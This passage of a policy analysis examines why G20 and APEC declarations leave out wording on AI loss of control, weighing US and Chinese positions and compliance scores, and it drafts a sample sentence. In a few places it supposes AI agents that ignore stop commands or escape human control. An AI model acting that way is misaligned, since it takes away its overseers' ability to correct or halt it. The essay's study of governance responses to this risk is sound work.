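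Kratsios was blunter the following February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that rules for AI must be local. He also criticised policy that focused on "safety and speculative risks" instead of "concrete opportunities", and warned that fear could hold AI back as it had held back nuclear power.

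American policy cannot explain why all six texts leave out loss of control. Biden's administration approved three of them, and its officials had accepted the warning about loss of control in the Bletchley Declaration. The United States did not join the Johannesburg declaration, but the other members still left it out. American opposition could explain the omission only at Gyeongju and Shenzhen, and even there it may have been just one of several reasons.

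Analysts also disagree about how much American policy changed in 2025. Michael Depp of CNAS wrote that Washington had long been sceptical of bodies like the UN making enforceable rules for AI, and called the Action Plan "less of a policy shift than a rhetorical doubling down". The Stimson Center, by contrast, heard a different tone from the United States at the Security Council. Both can be right, because Biden's officials willingly approved non-binding warnings and principles. Wording about loss of control in a G20 declaration would also be non-binding.

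It therefore matters what the current administration objects to, but reports of Trump's speech to APEC leaders in Shenzhen differ on a key word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) and Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), say he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The two words sound alike, so somebody may have misheard. "Globalist" fits better with what his officials had been saying. Neither version rules out a sentence that only names a danger, although his officials might see such a sentence as a first step towards rules.

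Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, gave the most useful account of what the administration might accept. In June 2026 he said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he added that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

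Most of Helberg's examples are things that people do to each other with AI. Five months later, leaders in Shenzhen named harms of the same kind. This suggests that the administration is willing to accept wording on misuse (level 2) but is less comfortable with wording on what AI systems might do by themselves.

At home, though, it takes the behaviour of AI systems more seriously. The Action Plan describes the inner workings of frontier AI as "poorly understood", which is close to what governments wrote at Bletchley. It also asks the Pentagon's research agency to start a programme on AI control, among other things, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they cannot predict. In June 2026 Trump also signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models for cybersecurity and national security risks before release, Nextgov reported.

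Some of the reluctance is about China. In his Atlantic Council article on Johannesburg, Konstantinos Komaitis described a feeling in parts of Washington that "global cooperation simply helps China". But the administration has not given up on international bodies altogether. According to Tech Policy Press, the Action Plan also directs officials to use them to argue for approaches that promote innovation, which they did successfully at Chapel Hill.

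### China's preference for other venues

China talks about human control more than the United States does, but rarely in economic forums. Ma Zhaoxu, its deputy foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that it was essential to ensure that "AI remains under human control", according to the United Nations transcript. He left this out when he presented China's plans for APEC in 2026.

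Xi made a similar distinction on 19 November 2026. He told APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and offered 20 million dollars for APEC cooperation, according to IANS. He raised human control the same day in his separate talks with Trump.

China has its own projects for governing AI. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan to carry it out in July 2025. The plan covers infrastructure, uses of AI across sectors, data quality and security, and cooperation to narrow the digital divide, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025). China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI. In July 2026, Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards at an AI conference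 in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

With this many projects elsewhere, China has less need of APEC, but as host it was still free to choose what to propose. There are at least three plausible reasons why it didn't propose human control.

China may have expected the Americans to refuse any mention of loss of control. Even its milder wording on safety was left out of the final text. China also needed American consent on trade and connectivity, which it seems to have cared about more. Xi could raise human control in a private meeting without putting a declaration at risk.

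Or China may mean something narrower by the phrase "human control". At the Security Council, Ma used it in the same sentence as a call to prevent weapons that operate without human intervention, then turned to military AI. If Chinese diplomats mostly associate human control with weapons, they would see little reason to put it in a text about hospitals and factories. But Xi's statements to Trump were not limited to weapons.

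Commercial interest could also have played a part. At APEC, China was presenting itself as a supplier of affordable AI to developing economies, and a warning that people might lose control of AI would not have helped it sell. Nor would such a warning have helped the United States, which came to Incheon with an export programme.

China's preferences help explain why it has not pressed for wording on loss of control in any of the six texts, but not why the European Union, Britain, Canada or Japan has not managed to add it. China accepted the stronger wording at Bletchley when another government wrote it.

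### Leaving the subject to other bodies

Perhaps governments deal with loss of control elsewhere. By 2024 they had a series of AI summits for frontier risks, and the United States and China had discussed AI in bilateral talks. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has also existed since September 2025 and is to meet every year from 2026. Its topics include the safe development of AI systems and the gaps in what developing countries can do with AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A sherpa could reasonably think that a paragraph on loss of control in a G20 declaration would add nothing.

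This fits 2023 and 2024 well. In Lima, for example, Biden and Xi dealt with AI and nuclear weapons in a separate meeting of their own. The Trump administration may also prefer bilateral arrangements in principle. Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) observes that it has favoured transactional deals over multilateralism. The channel the US and China agreed for AI incidents is a deal of this kind.

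The idea that the G20 left frontier risks to the AI summits on purpose fits 2026 less well, because by then the summits had largely shifted their focus away from safety. Kratsios welcomed this shift in India, saying that governments had gone from talking about safety to calling for action and then to considering impact. If the G20 had made a deliberate choice, some member might have suggested taking these risks back after the shift.

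The UN does not clearly cover loss of control either. The Security Council debate in 2025 was about peace and security, while the General Assembly's discussion the next day left out military AI and concentrated on social, economic and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association. A civilian AI agent that its developers could no longer stop would fall only partly within either discussion. The Global Dialogue could take up such a case under safe development, but Kratsios has dismissed the Dialogue as one of many forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

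When G20 leaders deliberately give a job to another body, they usually name it. In New Delhi they sent questions about crypto-assets to the Financial Stability Board and asked the IMF for a report on digital currencies. They have also recognised the UN's general role in AI, but they have never written that frontier AI or loss of control belongs to another body. The division of labour therefore seems to have developed without a decision by the leaders, though some negotiators may well have used it as an argument.

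### Doubt that the risk is real

Some governments may leave out loss of control because they don't believe it is a real risk. Kratsios's phrase "speculative risks" is the clearest public sign of this from a member government of either forum. But Trump has been less dismissive. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he called AI almost completely good but told APEC leaders that people had to watch it and be very careful.

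Even governments that fund research on loss of control don't always mention it. Britain has an AI Security Institute and provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by scientists from many countries. David Lammy, its deputy prime minister, told the Security Council in 2025 that "super intelligence is on the horizon". But the dangers he listed were new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and accidental escalation between states, according to the United Nations transcript. Most of these are problems of misuse or war. Lammy may have chosen them to suit the council, which deals with war, and not because he doubted other dangers.

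The Bletchley Declaration is evidence that doubt about the risk does not fully explain the omission, because governments that thought the risk was imaginary would have had good reason to resist its sentence about "catastrophic" harm. But a government can approve a sentence without strongly believing it, particularly when the host has called a summit on the subject. The same government might not defend that sentence in G20 negotiations against a member who disliked it.

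To an outsider, doubt about loss of control would look much the same as indifference to it. A delegate who thinks loss of control is science fiction does not need to say so, because pointing out that the G20 is an economic forum is more polite and probably more effective.

### What only the drafts could settle

The table compares the explanations against the six texts adopted since Bletchley.

| Explanation | Texts it fits | Main difficulty |
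|---|---|---|
| Economic mandate | All six, APEC's better than the G20's | G20 leaders have written about war, nuclear weapons and terrorism |
| Consensus among members who want access | All six | Several of these members accepted the Bletchley wording |
| Reuse of agreed language | San Francisco, Rio and Johannesburg | Negotiators added and removed other wording on AI |
| American policy since 2025 | Gyeongju and Shenzhen | The wording was also missing under Biden and at Johannesburg |
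| China's preference for other venues | All six, but only for China's own silence | Other members could have proposed the wording |
| Division of labour | San Francisco, Lima and Rio best | Leaders never referred the subject to another body |
| Doubt about the risk | Unknown | Most G20 governments accepted a warning of catastrophic harm |

The forums' mandate and need for consensus are consistent with the omission in every case, but both are permanent constraints that leaders have overcome when they wanted to. The deciding factor was probably that no member wanted wording on control risk enough to argue for it. That would explain why the wording is missing under both American administrations and when the United States was absent. American policy then made an unlikely addition even less likely, and may have kept some milder wording on safety out of the APEC texts.

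Any explanation for the omission is inferred from silence, and the published texts cannot confirm it. Members may have thought loss of control fell outside the forums' mandate, left it to other bodies, doubted the risk, or simply not been interested. Any of these would produce a declaration that does not mention loss of control and shows no trace of a dispute. So would quiet objections from the United States or Russia, if the other members gave way early.

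Drafting records could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the host's first draft of the Rio declaration had a sentence on frontier AI and a later draft did not, somebody objected, and margin comments might show who and on what grounds. If no draft ever had such a sentence, the best explanation is that nobody sponsored one. For Shenzhen, the drafts would also show whether China ever asked for human control or decided against doing so before the negotiations began. Even complete records would not reveal whether a delegate who cited the mandate privately doubted the risk.

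## What a sentence in a declaration changes

G20 members carry out most of what their leaders promise on AI, judging by the scores of the G20 Research Group in Toronto. But the scores are not enough to establish that a declaration caused any government to act. The group would also probably never score a sentence that only named loss of control as a risk.

### How the Toronto group checks promises

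The G20 Research Group picks a few commitments from each declaration, such as nine of the 290 from New Delhi, and spends about a year looking for public evidence that members have acted on them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group then converts the average into a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%. A score of 50% could therefore mean that half the members complied fully and the rest not at all, or that all of them complied in part.

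Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, put G20 compliance with digital commitments at 75%, slightly above the 71% for all subjects. *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit, reports lower G7 compliance for digital and AI commitments (74%) than overall (78%). These differences are small and based on about 20 commitments in each forum, so they may not mean much.

The table gives the most relevant scores from the last few rounds. The Rome scores come from Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov (2022), in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report*, and the Rio scores come from Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*.

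| Summit and promise | Score | Average for that summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome 2021: implement the G20 AI Principles | 73% | 73% | Full | Full |
| New Delhi 2023: cooperate on AI and discuss its governance | 100% | 85% | Full | Full |
| Rio 2024: make digital platforms more transparent (no AI promise checked) | 79% | 70% | Partial | Full |

The New Delhi test was much easier than the Rome one, so the rise from 73% to 100% on AI does not mean that governments did more after New Delhi. For full marks on Rome, a member had to take strong action, backed by things like money or legislation, in all five areas that the 2019 annex recommends to governments, and also do something for small firms. Ten of the 20 members assessed did so. For New Delhi, a member had to promote international cooperation and discussion of AI governance, and spoken support could count. Argentina's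 evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and a UN resolution that no country had opposed. Russia also got full marks on AI, although it had the lowest overall score of any member.

Many sentences in a declaration are never scored for compliance because they don't count as commitments under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Under the manual, "welcome" does not create a commitment, so by its standard the leaders made none when they welcomed the G20 AI Principles at Osaka. Statements that only identify a priority don't count either, so leaders who called loss of control a serious risk would also have to say what they would do about it to make a commitment.

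### Why the scores cannot show cause and effect

Under the manual, "strict causality between the summit commitment and compliant action is not required". If a government decides in spring to hold a conference on international AI rules in October, and the G20 leaders promise such discussions in September, the conference counts as compliance even though it would have happened anyway. Such cases are probably common, because negotiators find it easiest to agree to things their governments already plan to do.

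In *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, Kirton and Rapson looked for patterns in 5,407 compliance scores from 2008 to 2018. Compliance was about 12% higher for promises with strongly binding words, such as "pledge", and about 4% higher when ministers had met on the same subject. It was 15% lower for promises with a specific date, which they attributed to deadlines being harder to meet. So a high score can mean that the promise was easy to keep. Together, the factors they tested explained only about 7% of the variation in scores, and they warned against assuming that any of the effects were causal.

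A change of government seems to matter more than the wording. The United States scored 94% on the New Delhi commitments and 27% on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any member. Biden's administration had approved both declarations, but Trump took office two months after the Rio summit. China's score fell only from 78% to 77%. The two rounds covered different commitments, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in the American score.

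### What governments did with the AI Principles

The first of several OECD reviews of national AI policies, *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), was for the G20's digital officials. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's summary, *OECD Report Examines Implementation of AI Principles*, most of the initiatives in the review were very recent, and many national strategies covered several principles at once. The timing is consistent with governments acting on the principles, but also with governments taking an interest in AI at about the same time for other reasons.

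A later OECD review covers policies reported to its online observatory by May 2023. They include national strategies, ethics frameworks, AI-specific regulation and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. A catalogue like this can show that a policy is consistent with the principles, but not that a government adopted it because of them.

The United States and China both got full marks for implementing the principles after the Rome summit. But the test covered only research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. It left out the half of the annex on safety and "human determination". The two governments were competing for leadership in AI, so they had good reason to pay for research and training even without the principles.

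China and the United States have diverged on safety policy. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal policy has since moved towards deregulation, while American states have passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The G20 AI Principles stayed the same throughout and are loose enough to fit all of these policies.

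### The case for adding a sentence

The best argument for including a sentence on loss of control in a G20 declaration is that G20 negotiators would reuse it in later ones. They have kept the New Delhi list of AI issues but never used the Bletchley paragraph on frontier AI, so wording seems much more likely to be reused in the forum that first adopted it.

A sentence in a declaration can also spread to other forums. In its *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank, expects negotiators at the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and elsewhere to draw on the Johannesburg declaration. A diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* called the G20 a "ginger group", meaning one that prods other bodies into making decisions. Dawe and colleagues point out that summits can establish norms and change how people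 discuss a problem, effects that compliance scores do not measure.

A sentence could also give officials a mandate. A finance ministry official who wants to work out how banks should report AI agents that ignore a stop command currently has no G20 text to cite. With one, she could ask for staff and put the subject on a working group's agenda. A sentence that requests something specific, such as a report, would help her much more than one that only names the risk.

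Finally, the United States and China would have a common description of the problem. If both had recently written that AI systems might escape human control, it would be harder for either to treat such a case as outside their new channel for AI incidents. The Bletchley Declaration already contains such a description, but Biden's administration accepted it, and Trump's may not feel bound by it. The current administration would have agreed to a new text itself.

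### The case against

A sentence in a declaration might replace action, because a minister who is asked why nobody has to test frontier models before release could answer that G20 leaders have addressed the matter. The New Delhi scores show that a government can keep a promise on AI by doing very little.

Negotiators might also weaken the sentence until it was worse than nothing. If "loss of human control" in a draft became "challenges related to advanced technologies" in the agreed text, later negotiators would start from the weaker phrase. "Appropriate human oversight" has not become any more specific since 2023. But the G20 has no existing wording on loss of control, so a weak sentence would do harm mainly if it kept out a stronger one later.

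A government that insists on the sentence may also have to give up something on debt or trade, and an open fight could make other members wary of milder terms like "safety", which APEC leaders left out at Gyeongju. In a 2025 review of its own work, the G20 listed a broadening agenda among the causes of its declining effectiveness. But Kirton found that members tend to comply better on subjects with many commitments, and concluded that the evidence on balance favours a fuller agenda. One more sentence on AI would add little to a declaration with more than a hundred commitments.

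A sentence that only named the risk would be worth having if it took little bargaining, but not if it required a major concession. Asking a particular body for a report would justify more bargaining, because someone would have to produce it.

### What outside groups have asked for

Business groups have mostly asked for help with using AI. In September 2025, a task force of the B20, the G20's official business group, called for "the ethical adoption of artificial intelligence", along with affordable connectivity, digital skills and productive use of the internet (Daily Maverick, 2025). APEC's business advisers wanted "innovation-friendly" approaches. "Adoption" refers to how companies use AI, so a firm could adopt a model ethically without anyone having checked that it can be shut down.

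In *AI and the G20*, a brief for the Rio summit, University of Sheffield researcher Stal (2024) argues that the G20 has "both the influence and capacity to lead" on AI, citing its response to the 2007–2008 financial crisis. After that crisis, though, the leaders also created the Financial Stability Board to do the technical work.

In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen and Narendra Modi called for global frameworks that would have gone further, but neither mentioned loss of control.

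### A sentence from phrases both governments have accepted

A drafter would not need new vocabulary. This invented sentence would be at level 4 on the wording scale:

> "We will work together to mitigate risks from AI, including unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, and to promote safe, secure, and trustworthy AI with appropriate human oversight."

Apart from a few joining words, all of it comes from texts that the United States and China both approved:

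| Phrase | Source |
|---|---|
| "We will work together", "mitigate risks" and "promote" | G20 New Delhi declaration, 2023 |
| "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | G20 Rio de Janeiro declaration, 2024 |
| "Appropriate human oversight" | G20 New Delhi declaration, and repeated at Bletchley and Rio |

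Accepting the phrases separately does not oblige either government to accept them together. At Bletchley, the words about control referred to frontier AI and followed the word "potential", and a cautious negotiator might ask to restore both limits.

The Toronto group could count the sentence as a commitment because it uses the word "will". But governments could "work together" just by holding a meeting, so all of them might get full marks again. The leaders could prevent this by adding a sentence that asks the Financial Stability Board to report within a year on AI agents in banking that their operators cannot stop. American officials oppose creating a new institution, but the Board already exists, and the United States and China both belong to it. However, the report would cover only finance, so it would leave out a company's own laboratory.

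All the phrases date from Biden's presidency. Trump's administration might approve much of the sentence, but it has not accepted the words about control in any published joint text.
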